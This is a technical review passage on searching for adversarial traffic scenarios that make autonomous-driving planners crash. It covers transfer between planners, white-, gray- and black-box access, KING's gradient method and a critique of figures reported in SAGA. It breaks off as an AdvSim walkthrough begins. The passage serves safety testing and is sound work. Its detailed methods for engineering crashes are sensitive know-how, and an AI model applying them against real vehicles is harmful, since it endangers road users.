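# Transfer of Adversarial Driving Scenarios Across Planners and Levels of Access

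## Driving stacks, adversarial scenarios and levels of access

An automated driving system is software that drives a vehicle using sensor data. Developers and outside researchers test these systems in simulation as well as on the road because the situations that lead to crashes are rare in ordinary traffic. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions fill less than 0.03% of real driving time. Waiting for these interactions is slow and staging them with real cars is dangerous, so testers use a search program to find them in simulation. The program alters the motion of other vehicles in a simulated scene, runs the system under test, scores how dangerous the outcome was, and uses the score to choose the next alteration. An adversarial scenario is a traffic situation found by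 such a search. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the system under test drives.

A search for adversarial scenarios has to run against a particular driving system. A company can test its own software as often as it likes, while an outside tester may have only an open research system and a different simulator. A scenario transfers if it was found against one system and also breaks another. Earlier research on image classifiers found that an image altered to fool one network often, but by no means always, fools a second. Transfer between driving systems is harder to reason about because the system under test moves in response to the scenario, and a small difference in speed can prevent the crash. Nearly all the published experiments use open research software, so applying their results to commercial systems is an extrapolation.

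### Where an adversarial vehicle enters

A driving stack is all the software between the sensors and the steering, throttle and brake. Within it, the planner decides the ego vehicle's trajectory. A modular stack divides the work among separate programs. Pylot, the open-source stack tested in *MoDitector* (2025), has four such programs. Perception turns camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of objects, prediction forecasts where the objects will go, planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into vehicle commands.

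In a modular stack, an adversarial vehicle reaches the planner only as an entry in the object list, and only if perception detects it in the sensor data. The simulator therefore has to generate new sensor data each time the search moves the vehicle. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this by editing recorded lidar. It deletes the vehicle's points, inserts the vehicle at its new position and removes any points it would now hide. The last step matters because a vehicle can cause a crash by blocking the view of a pedestrian as well as by getting in the way.

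An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with a single trained network. TransFuser, a research planner of this kind, takes a camera image and a lidar grid and outputs four future points for the vehicle to drive through, which a simple controller follows. The network still receives the adversarial vehicle as pixels and lidar points, but it may not contain an object list that a tester can inspect. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 testers, of whom 80 worked on modular stacks and 20 on end-to-end ones.

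Much research on adversarial scenarios skips the sensors and tests a planner that reads true object positions from the simulator. One such planner is AIM-BEV, which *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues) tests alongside TransFuser. Its input is a top-down grid of 192 by 192 cells, at five cells per metre, with separate layers for the road, the lanes and other vehicles. The adversarial vehicle is a polygon in the vehicle layer, so moving it takes almost no computation and the planner never fails to detect it.

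How much this shortcut leaves out depends on the system. Seyam and colleagues sorted the collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, on a benchmark of stationary, frontal and side encounters. In 95.9% of the collisions, the network had detected the other vehicle. A position-level search should therefore find most of the important failures of such a planner. However, the criterion was lenient (detection in about half or more of the relevant frames, at 5 to 35 metres), and Wang and colleagues' scenarios lowered the detection precision of one lidar-based system from 81.7% to 72.7%. In scenes with a lot of occlusion, the split between detected and undetected vehicles probably differs from the benchmark's.

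### The search as one optimization problem

Hanselmann and colleagues write the search in a form that covers most of the methods in use. Let there be $N$ adversarial vehicles and $T$ time steps. At step $t$ adversary $i$ has a control $u^i_t$, consisting of an acceleration and a steering angle. These controls are the unknowns. Everything else follows from them:

$$s^i_{t+1} = \kappa(s^i_t, u^i_t), \qquad o_t = R(s_t, M), \qquad u^0_t = \pi(o_t)$$

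The motion model $\kappa$ moves each vehicle from its state $s^i_t$ (position, heading and speed) to the next one. The renderer $R$ turns the state of all vehicles and the map $M$ into whatever the system under test takes as input, be it a grid or a set of camera images. The system under test, $\pi$, returns the ego vehicle's own control, for which the index is 0. After $T$ steps the search has a complete record of the scene and gives it a danger score:

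$$J(u;\pi) = -\,d_{\text{ego}} - \lambda\, c_{\text{col}} - \gamma\, c_{\text{road}}, \qquad u^* = \arg\max_u J(u;\pi)$$

Here $d_{\text{ego}}$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary, $c_{\text{col}}$ penalizes adversaries that come too close to one another, and $c_{\text{road}}$ penalizes leaving the drivable area. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much realism counts relative to danger. Hanselmann and colleagues minimize the same terms with the signs reversed. Their scenes last 20 seconds at four steps a second, so with four adversaries the search optimizes 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers.

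The optimum $u^*$ depends on how one particular system $\pi$ drives. Transfer concerns how large $J(u^*;\pi')$ remains when another system $\pi'$ replaces $\pi$. The planner used in the search is called the source planner, and the planner on which the tester then tries $u^*$ is called the target planner.

Other searches keep the same structure but change the score. Seyam and colleagues add a timing term so that the attacker and the ego vehicle reach the meeting point at the same moment. Wang and colleagues reward plans that depart from what a human driver did in the recorded scene.

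If a score rewards only proximity, an attacker can do well by ramming the ego vehicle in a way that no planner could avoid. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, call a scenario generic if no controller could keep the system safe in it, and controller-specific if the failure depends on the controller under test. A generic scenario transfers to every planner, so it can't separate good planners from bad ones. High transfer therefore means little until the tester has checked that the scenarios are solvable, meaning that some feasible ego trajectory avoids the collision. Seyam and colleagues looked for an escape path that stays 4 metres clear of the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, and discarded the 15% of their attacks that had none. In tests by Hanselmann and colleagues, a rule-based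 expert with full information failed to solve around 20% of the scenarios.

### The bicycle model

The motion model $\kappa$ is there to stop the search from inventing impossible movements. Most methods use the kinematic bicycle model. *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) lists the simplifications that lead to it: one steerable wheel stands for the two front wheels and one fixed wheel for the two rear ones, the body neither pitches nor rolls, and the tires do not slip sideways. In the discrete-time form of *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020), a vehicle at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\psi$ and speed $v$ moves as follows under acceleration $a$ and steering angle $\delta$:

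$$\beta_t = \arctan\!\left(\tfrac{b}{L}\tan\delta_t\right)$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\, v_t\cos(\psi_t+\beta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \Delta t\, v_t\sin(\psi_t+\beta_t)$$

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \Delta t\,\tfrac{v_t}{L}\cos\beta_t\tan\delta_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\, a_t$$

$L$ is the wheelbase, here 2.88 metres, and $b$ is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of mass, here half of $L$. $\beta$ is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre travels.

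Suppose an adversary drives along the $x$ axis at 10 m/s, steering 5 degrees to the left and braking at 2 m/s², and the time step is a quarter of a second. Then $\beta$ is about 2.5 degrees. In one step the car moves 2.50 metres forward and 0.11 metres to the left, its heading turns by 4.3 degrees, and its speed falls to 9.5 m/s. With the same controls, the next step adds another 0.28 metres to the left because the car now points that way. After a full second the car has moved 1.37 metres sideways and is partway into the next lane. An early steering command therefore affects every later position. Because the equations are smooth, a computer can also calculate how much the final gap to the ego vehicle would change if the adversary steered slightly more at the start.

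Searching over controls instead of positions keeps the adversary from jumping sideways, provided that the search also keeps steering and acceleration within realistic limits, but it does not make every path drivable. According to *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), the curvature in this model depends only on steering angle and wheelbase, so the model cannot represent a car that runs wide at speed. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that the model holds while lateral acceleration stays below half the friction coefficient times gravity. The step above produces about 3.0 m/s², which is within the limit of about 4.9 m/s² on dry asphalt, where the coefficient is near 1. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.5, the limit falls to about 2.5 m/s², and a real car might not follow the computed path.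 The model also needs axle positions, which have not been measured for vehicles taken from recorded traffic. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) avoids this problem by treating $\beta$ itself as the control.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The equations above describe closed-loop testing, in which at every step the ego vehicle carries out its plan, the scene changes in response, and the planner plans again from the resulting state. In open-loop testing, the planner produces a plan for a fixed recording, and the tester compares that plan with what happened in the recording.

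Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation can rank the same planners in opposite orders. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) shows this in a scene from nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, chooses a different lane from the human driver in the recording. Its open-loop score is low because its plan is far from the human's path, but in closed loop it stays in its lane to the end and scores well. PDM-Open, a small network trained to predict the human's path, chooses the human's lane and gets a high open-loop score. When it drives in the simulator, its small errors accumulate because each prediction starts from where the last one left the car, and the car leaves the road before the scene ends.

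The pattern held over 1,118 scenarios. The old rule scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 77 in closed loop, while PDM-Open scored 86 and 54. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score in the comparison even though it takes no input about other road users and so cannot react to them, which makes that score a poor guide to collisions.

Better open-loop measures exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) scores eight planners on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark with safety terms, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and finds a rank correlation of 0.90. For the collision component alone, the correlation is 0.45. Eight planners is a small sample, and the collision component, which matters most here, is a weaker predictor than the full score. *ContinualDrive* (2026) describes an update to one planner that cut its open-loop path error by 1.5 metres but lowered its closed-loop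 score from 0.528 to 0.454. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists reasons for such disagreements. The simplest is that an open-loop test evaluates the planner in situations the human driver got into, while a closed-loop test evaluates it in situations it got into itself.

Adversarial attacks usually succeed less often in closed loop than in open loop, because the planner can brake or steer while the attack unfolds. *KG-ASG* (2026) notes this difference and warns against comparing the two success rates. *AdvSim* reports open-loop collision rates. The system receives one second of lidar data and returns a five-second plan, which the simulator carries out unchanged. A vehicle that replanned every tenth of a second might have avoided some of those collisions.

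Closed loop refers only to the ego vehicle. The other vehicles may follow a recording, as in the non-reactive version of nuPlan, or respond to the ego vehicle, as in its reactive version.

### What can transfer, and across which gap

Transfer of adversarial scenarios can mean several things. In the simplest sense, a fixed recorded scenario, which lists each adversary's positions over time, causes a crash when a different planner drives the ego vehicle. Such a scenario is easy to store and share, but it is brittle because the collision depends on the ego vehicle being in a certain place at a certain moment. Hanselmann and colleagues took scenarios in which AIM-BEV always crashed and tried them again after training AIM-BEV a little longer on ordinary traffic. The collision rate dropped from 100% to 57%. The extra training contained no dangerous scenes, so the planner probably just drove slightly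 differently, and the adversaries, whose paths the search had fixed, no longer met it at the right time.

A reactive adversary policy is a rule or a network that chooses the adversary's next control from the current state of the scene. It can wait for a slower ego vehicle or speed up for a faster one. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) tests this on four scenarios by switching the other vehicles' replanning on and off. Replanning raised the success rate by 23% and made a significant difference in half of the scenarios. Success meant staging the situation the tester described, not causing a crash, so the increase is evidence of better timing but not direct evidence of more dangerous scenarios. A reactive policy also makes it less clear what has transferred, since each target planner faces different traffic.

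A scenario type is vaguer still. In a cut-in, for example, a vehicle from the neighbouring lane moves in close ahead of the ego vehicle. The type doesn't specify speeds or distances, so the tester has to choose them for each new planner, but it may well be the most portable of all. Hanselmann and colleagues searched for crashes separately against AIM-BEV and TransFuser, then grouped the solvable ones by geometry. Cut-ins, rear-end collisions and head-on collisions were the most frequent failures of both. However, both planners had learned by imitating an expert in ordinary traffic in the same simulator, so their shared weaknesses are not very surprising.

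Finally, the training benefit may transfer, meaning that a planner improves after training on scenarios found against another one. Seyam and colleagues measured this for DiffusionDrive. Training on scenes found against DiffusionDrive itself lowered its closed-loop collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on scenes found against SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, lowered it by 6.7 points. This result does not show how often the SparseDrive scenes made DiffusionDrive crash before training, because training on a scene can help a planner that did not crash in it and can fail to help one that did.

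An adversarial scenario may have to cross one or more gaps to transfer. Most people think of the gap between planners, where the planner changes and the simulator stays the same. The gap between a surrogate and the real planner appears when the tester searches against a stand-in, such as a simplified copy, because the real planner is out of reach or takes too much compute to run. Here, unlike in the gap between planners, the tester has built the stand-in to resemble the target, so the size of the gap depends on how good the copy is. The gap between simulators, or between a simulator and the road, exists even if the planner stays the same. *RECAST* (2026) reports that a single camera-based planner had different closed-loop outcomes when only the rendering of the other vehicles changed.

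Real projects tend to cross several gaps at once. Seyam and colleagues search against a surrogate planner that takes true positions as input, generate video of the resulting scenes for the real planner, and then measure collisions in a simulator that uses a different rendering method. If a scene causes a crash in the search but not in the simulator, the tester cannot tell from the outcome alone which gap was responsible.

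### What the tester can see and compute

Which search a tester can run depends on access to the system under test. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can compute | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The planner's weights or code, and so every internal value | Gradients of the danger score through the planner | The developer; anyone, if the planner is open |
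| Gray-box | The driving, plus some internal signals such as detections, predictions or trajectory costs | A danger score that includes those signals, but no gradients through the whole system | The developer's test teams; users of open modular stacks |
| Black-box | Only the driving, on scenarios that the tester chooses | One score per run, and a search that learns from these scores | Contractors, or researchers with a runnable copy |
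| No-query | Nothing during the search; afterwards, how the system handles finished scenarios | A search against some other planner | Competitors and most academics, where the stack is commercial |

A regulator may fall into any of these rows, depending on what the law obliges the company to hand over.

In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 90% of respondents who tested modular stacks as whole systems used black-box methods. Of those who tested end-to-end stacks, 65% used black-box methods, 50% used gray-box methods and none used white-box methods (respondents could name more than one). Liao and colleagues explain the lack of white-box testing by saying that the inner workings of such networks are inaccessible. That explanation seems too strong, since only twenty people answered this part of the survey, and Seyam and colleagues compute gradients through the planning heads of two end-to-end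 networks without difficulty.

A tester with gray-box access to a modular stack can read the messages its modules exchange. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a tool that monitors these messages in Apollo, an industry-grade stack, and records the perception networks' outputs. *MoDitector* also intervenes after a crash, replacing one module's output with the true values and rerunning the scenario to confirm that errors in that module alone caused the failure.

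Authors use the word gray-box for quite different things, and a reader who compares papers has to look up each definition:

- In *AESOP* (2026), an attack on chains of neural networks, the attacker knows the layout of the chain and can query each component, without weights or gradients. This is close to the table's meaning.
- In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, or has similar training data.
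- Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, study attacks through a display on the back of a car. Their gray-box attacker has the weights of the victim's model, or of a similar one, but no live outputs. In the table's terms that is white-box access or a surrogate planner, and their black-box attacker, who relies on transfer, comes closest to no-query access.
- For Yang and Ozay it is the physical system whose equations the tester knows, while the controller remains unknown. They point out themselves that another paper uses the term differently.

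The term "black-box" is also ambiguous. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), a black-box attacker knows the architecture and prepares the attack on another model of the same design. Software testers have used these terms for longer, but *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the distinction between them as "not always clear".

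Access to the planner is also separate from access to the simulator. Hanselmann and colleagues had the weights of both AIM-BEV and TransFuser. They could compute gradients through the whole loop for AIM-BEV, because a differentiable program draws its grid, but not for TransFuser, because its images come from the graphics engine of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gradients can't pass through that engine. The obstacle for Seyam and colleagues is compute. Rendering one 5.4-second clip takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so even a gradient-free search with the real planner in the loop would need roughly 4,300 GPU-hours to produce fifty scenes. Yang and Ozay assume the opposite combination, a simulator with known equations and a closed planner, which is more likely for a tester who faces a proprietary stack.

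## Searching with the planner's gradients

With white-box access, a tester can compute a gradient, which shows how much the danger score would change with a slight change in each of the adversaries' controls. In a black-box search, the tester gets only one score per run and has to guess which changes helped. After a single run, a gradient shows which way to adjust all 640 controls in a four-adversary scene. KING, published by Hanselmann and colleagues in 2022, is still the clearest example of this approach. They found that the planner's own gradients added very little. Nearly all of the benefit came from gradients through the motion of the other cars, which a tester can compute without the planner's weights.

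### What KING minimizes

KING starts from harmless traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues choose a route for the ego vehicle through a junction, put one, two or four other cars on routes that pass close by, and have a rule-based driver control those cars without collisions. The search then repeatedly simulates the 20-second scene with the planner driving the ego vehicle, computes a cost from the recorded positions, works backwards through the motion equations to find the cost's gradient, and slightly changes each of the other cars' acceleration and steering commands to lower the cost. It stops when the ego vehicle collides. A collision counts only if the other cars have stayed on the road and have not hit one another.

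The cost is the danger score $J$ with its sign reversed, $C = d_{\text{ego}} + \lambda c_{\text{col}} + \gamma c_{\text{road}}$. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material for KING*, define the three terms as follows:

$$d_{\text{ego}} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d(s^0_t, s^i_t), \qquad c_{\text{col}} = -\min\Big(\min_{i\neq j,\,t} d(s^i_t, s^j_t),\ \tau\Big)$$

$$c_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_t\sum_k (g * M_{\text{off}})(p^i_{t,k})$$

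Here $d$ is the distance between the nearest points of two cars' outlines. The first term averages each adversary's distance to the ego vehicle over the whole scene and takes the smallest average, so the search pulls only one car towards the ego vehicle. The second term matters only when two adversaries come within $\tau$ = 1.25 metres of each other. In the third term, $M_{\text{off}}$ marks the areas off the road, $p^i_{t,k}$ is a corner of adversary $i$, and $g$ is a Gaussian that blurs the road's edge, so the cost becomes large once a corner is about half a metre from that edge. The weight $\gamma$ is between 20 and 23, and $\lambda$ is 5 with two adversaries and 3 with four.

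With four adversaries, adding the two penalties to the distance term raised the share of scenes in which KING found valid collisions from 60% to 78.75%, presumably because without the penalties the adversaries often left the road or hit each other first.

### The direct and the indirect route

The cost depends on the planner only through the ego vehicle's position. A change in one adversary's control $u^i_k$ can therefore reach the cost at a later step $t$ in two ways:

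$$\frac{dC}{du^i_k} = \sum_{t>k}\left(\underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^i_t}\,\frac{ds^i_t}{du^i_k}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^0_t}\,\frac{ds^0_t}{du^i_k}}_{\text{indirect}}\right)$$

The direct route is through the change in the adversary's own position, which can be computed with only the bicycle model. Suppose a car with a 2.88-metre wheelbase drives straight at 10 m/s and turns its wheels by one degree for a single quarter-second step. After four seconds, the car is 0.59 metres further to the side if it turned them in the first step, and 0.02 metres if it turned them in the last. The direct gradient combines displacements like these with the effect of the car's position on the gap.

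On the indirect route, the adversary's new position changes what the planner receives, the planner brakes or steers differently, and the ego vehicle ends up somewhere else. The derivative follows a recursion:

$$\frac{ds^0_{t+1}}{du^i_k} = \frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial s^0_t}\frac{ds^0_t}{du^i_k} + \frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial u^0_t}\,\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial o_t}\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial s^i_t}\frac{ds^i_t}{du^i_k} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s^0_t}\frac{ds^0_t}{du^i_k}\right)$$

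This needs derivatives of the planner $\pi$ and the renderer $R$ at each of the 80 steps, which takes a lot of computation. The recursion also multiplies these derivatives together, which can make the gradients unstable. Hanselmann and colleagues ran into exploding gradients with this approach and had to cap the size of the gradients coming back through the rendered grid. They also had to replace hard thresholds in the ego vehicle's controllers and in the motion model with smooth approximations.

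KING drops the indirect term by treating the ego vehicle's last path as fixed when it computes how to move an adversary. It then reruns the scene, and the planner reacts to the changed adversary before the next update. Because each update starts from the planner's latest reaction, the error stays small as long as each update is small.

The direct route needs only a motion model for the adversaries and a record of where the ego vehicle went, so black-box access to the planner is enough if the tester controls the other cars in the simulation. Hanselmann and colleagues showed this on TransFuser, where the indirect route is unavailable because gradients can't pass through CARLA's graphics engine. With four adversaries, KING made both TransFuser and AIM-BEV collide in at least 80% of scenes.

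### KING against five black-box searches

The comparison with black-box search covers AIM-BEV only. Hanselmann and colleagues took 20 ego routes from each of four CARLA maps (Town03 to Town06) and ran each with one, two and four adversaries, which makes 240 scenes. Every search got 180 seconds per route on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The black-box methods were:

- random search, which tries random changes to the controls;
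- SimBA, a variant of random search that greedily pursues a better score;
- CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples a cloud of candidates and shifts it towards the better ones;
- Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next trial;
- Bandit-TD, which estimates a gradient from small trial changes.

Hanselmann and colleagues tuned the settings of the first four.

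| Search | Collisions, 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | All scenes | Seconds to reach 50% | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct route only | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 7.78 | 1.90 |
| KING, both routes | 81.25% | 76.25% | 80.00% | 79.17% | 14.09 | 3.26 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 8.17 | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 9.66 | 1.38 |
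| Bayesian optimization | 63.75% | 68.75% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 14.34 | 1.73 |
| SimBA | 60.00% | 71.25% | 61.25% | 64.17% | 15.84 | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | not reached | 4.43 |

Adding the indirect route to get the full gradient lowered the overall collision rate from 82.5% to 79.2%. The full gradient takes longer to compute, so it completed about 55 iterations in the time the direct route completed about 95. When Hanselmann and colleagues compared the two at an equal number of iterations, the results were similar. I would not read the gap as a real disadvantage, because it is only eight scenes out of 240, and it was twice as large in the first version of the paper, although the figures for all the other searches were the same. With four adversaries, the full gradient was ahead by one scene. For a planner like AIM-BEV, then, having the weights gave the tester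 almost no advantage.

The gap between KING and the black-box searches is harder to dismiss. KING broke 198 scenes and CMA-ES, the best of the others, broke 164. The paper's abstract reports this ratio as a "20% higher success rate"; the difference is 14 percentage points. KING had little advantage on the easy scenes. CMA-ES reached a 50% collision rate almost as quickly, and with a single adversary random search got there slightly sooner than KING. KING's lead in time appears with four adversaries, where it needed 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES needed 9.4. That fits the theory, since computing a gradient takes about as much work for 640 controls as for 160, while a black-box search has more directions to try.

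However, AIM-BEV was easy to break. Random changes to the controls were enough to cause a crash in two thirds of the scenes, and the planner collided on 17.5% of CARLA's dense hand-made intersection routes without any search. The size of KING's lead against a better planner is unknown.

The table also counts every valid collision, whether or not any driver could have avoided it. For KING with four adversaries, the rule-based expert could solve 76% of the collisions, which leaves about 48 useful scenes out of 80. Hanselmann and colleagues give no such figure for the five black-box searches, but they do for a cruder method, which shifts one car by up to two metres shortly before its closest approach to the ego vehicle. In its most productive setting, this method caused collisions in 61% of scenes, but the expert could solve only 53% of those collisions, which leaves about 26 useful scenes.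 If the black-box searches also produce a larger share of unavoidable collisions than KING does, the table understates the value of gradients. *AdvSim* also compares black-box algorithms, but not against a gradient method on this planner.

### From the bicycle model to CARLA

KING optimizes its scenes in a simplified simulation, where the bicycle model replaces CARLA's vehicle physics. Hanselmann and colleagues took the model and its parameters from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021), in which Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl fitted the model to CARLA's default car. During fitting, the model ran forward on its own predictions, and the training penalized differences between predicted and actual positions and headings, including errors that built up over several steps.

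Low speeds should also keep the bicycle model close to CARLA's physics in these scenes. The rule-based expert that AIM-BEV was trained to imitate, which also supplies the adversaries' starting trajectories, aims for 4 m/s on ordinary roads and 5 m/s in junctions. At 5 m/s, a car would have to turn in a radius of about five metres to reach the lateral acceleration at which the bicycle model becomes unreliable on dry asphalt, and few cars can turn much more tightly than that. A scenario in which the two cars overlap substantially should therefore still end in a collision when it is moved to CARLA.

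This is still an expectation, though, because Hanselmann and colleagues do not report replaying the finished scenarios under CARLA's own physics. They describe using the bicycle model to move the vehicles in all the searches, with CARLA supplying the maps and, for TransFuser, the sensor data. The evidence from the full simulator is indirect. After they trained AIM-BEV further on a mix of ordinary driving and solvable KING scenarios, its collision rate on CARLA's hand-made intersection routes fell from 17.5% to 8.1%. The same extra training on ordinary driving alone left the rate at 19.5%. So training on scenarios from the simplified simulation helped the planner in CARLA, but this does not show how many of the individual crashes would happen there.

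I expect the crashes to disappear in scenes with fast adversaries, slippery roads or vehicles that handle differently from CARLA's default car. Slight collisions are also at risk, because a small position error can turn a ten-centimetre bumper overlap into a safe pass. The more general problems of moving between simulators also apply.

*ReGentS* (2024) applied the same kind of search, optimization through a kinematic model, to recorded real traffic in Waymax, a simulator built by Waymo. It attributes two other problems, unstable optimization and unusable scenarios, to this move and proposes corrections for both.

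### Newer claims about black-box search

*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), printed in an IEEE journal in March 2026, presents a more recent gradient search. Its introduction makes a much stronger case against black-box search than KING's table does, stating that existing black-box attacks need more than 150 iterations on average to converge and succeed only 45% of the time.

I don't think anyone should rely on these two figures. *SAGA* describes no experiment that produced them, and the passage cites a paper about attacks on image classifiers. They can't have come from KING's experiments either. In 180 seconds, the fastest black-box search there had time for about 140 iterations, and four of the five black-box searches succeeded in 64% to 68% of scenes. In *SAGA*'s own results section, CMA-ES has a success rate of 67.50% with one adversary.

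That last number also appears in KING's table, to the second decimal. The 86.25% that Wang, Wu and colleagues report for their own method in the same setting is also identical to KING's result. Their test set-up matches KING's as well, with 80 routes from the same four towns, 20-second scenes and the same planner. They most likely reused KING's black-box results without running those searches again. If so, the comparison of computing times means little, because they used an RTX 4090, a far faster card, and they state no time limit per route in their protocol.

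Wang, Wu and colleagues claim a 2% improvement over KING in their abstract. With four adversaries, their best setting reached 80%, against KING's 78.75%, a difference of one scene in 80. The cost term that should keep adversaries apart lacks the minus sign it has in KING, so minimizing it as printed would pull them together, though this may be a misprint. The diversity figures are harder to explain. The paper sorts collisions into ten types and reports an entropy of 2.84 bits, a measure of how evenly the collisions spread over the types. It also reports that one type, side collisions on curved roads, makes up 52% of the total. With one type at 52%, the entropy over ten types cannot exceed about 2.5 bits, so the two figures can't describe the same set of collisions.

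Other recent work does not settle whether gradients work better than black-box queries. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) describes a generator that improves by reinforcement learning, using only danger scores from finished runs, and that outperforms its baselines against several combinations of black-box driving models. But this method searches over where the vehicles start, not how they then move, so it provides little evidence on whether gradients would have been better for the controls. The appendix to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reviews the field and describes optimization methods as efficient enough to run inside a planner's training loop, but it gives no head-to-head test of gradients against queries. KING's table from 2022 remains the best evidence, and it puts black-box search at about two thirds,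 not 45%.

### Where gradients run out

The indirect route doesn't work with rule-based planners because they decide by thresholds. The expert in KING predicts whether the outlines of two cars will overlap within the next second (or four seconds, in a junction). If so, its target speed drops to zero; otherwise it stays at 4 or 5 m/s. Moving an adversary slightly usually leaves the target speed unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the threshold, where the speed jumps and the derivative is undefined. It therefore gives a search no direction. STRIVE, a gradient method from about the same time, solves this by replacing the rule-based planner with a differentiable stand-in, while KING's direct route avoids the problem.

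Image renderers are the other obstacle. CARLA runs on the game engine Unreal, and according to *ALLUDE* (2026), attacks can't optimize directly through it because it doesn't provide derivatives. Phute et al. (2025), in *UNDREAM*, connected Unreal to a differentiable renderer, but they use the gradients to change the texture of an object's surface, not how a vehicle drives.

With generated video, compute is a separate barrier. If Seyam and colleagues dropped the indirect route, they would avoid computing derivatives through the renderer, but they would still have to render the video, which already takes too much compute for a search with the real planner in the loop. They therefore search against a distilled copy of the planner that needs no images.

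Some parts of a scenario have no gradient even in principle. *SPHINX* (2026) lists road layout, traffic-light states, the types of road user and which road users interact with the ego vehicle. A gradient search can refine the cut-in it starts with, but it can't add a pedestrian or turn a light red, so the tester has to vary these separately.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change makes the scene more dangerous even though a very different scene would be. When Hanselmann and colleagues replaced their optimizer, Adam, with L-BFGS, which takes longer and better-informed steps, the collision rate with four adversaries dropped from 78.75% to 65%. They attribute the drop to local minima and to the extra simulation runs that L-BFGS needs for each step. Adam can get stuck too, and KING's cost function probably makes the problem worse, because one term pulls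 the nearest car towards the ego vehicle and does not steer the search towards using a car further away.

Such a search also tends to return the same failure. It ends at the first collision, so each starting scene yields at most one, and the variety of the results depends on the variety of the starting traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues started from many different junctions, and their collisions spread fairly evenly over six groups. One type accounts for more than half of the collisions that Wang, Wu and colleagues found. A tester who wants different failures from one starting scene has to restart the search from different controls or penalize repeats, and KING does neither.

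The cost is made mostly of distances and penalizes adversaries only for leaving the road or hitting each other, so those that never come near the ego vehicle sometimes wander into the opposite lane or change lanes for no reason. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest a penalty for leaving the lane centre, but expect it to reduce the number and variety of the collisions. *KG-ASG* argues that when a search optimizes a stand-in for collision, the cause of the resulting crash can be ambiguous. This matters for transfer, because a tester who can't say why one planner crashed has little basis for predicting whether another will.

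### Different failures, or the same ones sooner

KING's experiments don't directly show whether gradients find different kinds of failure than black-box search does. Hanselmann and colleagues sorted KING's collisions into types but did not do the same for the black-box searches, and they do not report which scenes each method broke. The timings suggest that most of the failures are the same. CMA-ES and random search broke half of the scenes about as fast as KING did, which would be strange if gradients led to a different class of crash. KING broke 34 additional scenes within three minutes, but CMA-ES might have broken some of them with more time. When Hanselmann and colleagues extended the budget for one black-box method, Bandit-TD, it partly caught up with the other black-box searches. On this evidence, gradients through the adversaries' motion find the same kinds of failure, and more of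 them within a fixed budget.

The indirect route could find crashes caused by the planner's own reaction, as when it swerves away from one car into the path of another. A direct gradient treats the ego vehicle's path as fixed, so it finds such crashes only by accident. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect route will matter more as planners become harder to break, but AIM-BEV was too weak to test that. Crashes of this kind would depend closely on how one planner reacts, so they may well transfer worse than others. *ReGentS* lists the transfer of its scenarios to other driving systems as future work.

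## Searching with queries and partial internal signals

KING's direct gradient can steer a car into the ego vehicle's path, but it doesn't account for how a bus could hide a pedestrian from the lidar. A tester can find crashes caused by such occlusion by running the complete stack on each candidate scenario, because the score then reflects the stack's actual behavior. Each run is a query, and query-based methods differ mainly in how they use past scores to choose the next scenario.

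### AdvSim step by step

AdvSim starts from recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues had 5,000 driving logs from North American cities and looked in each for the six seconds in which a sample of possible ego paths most often ran into other vehicles. For each scene, the search works as follows:

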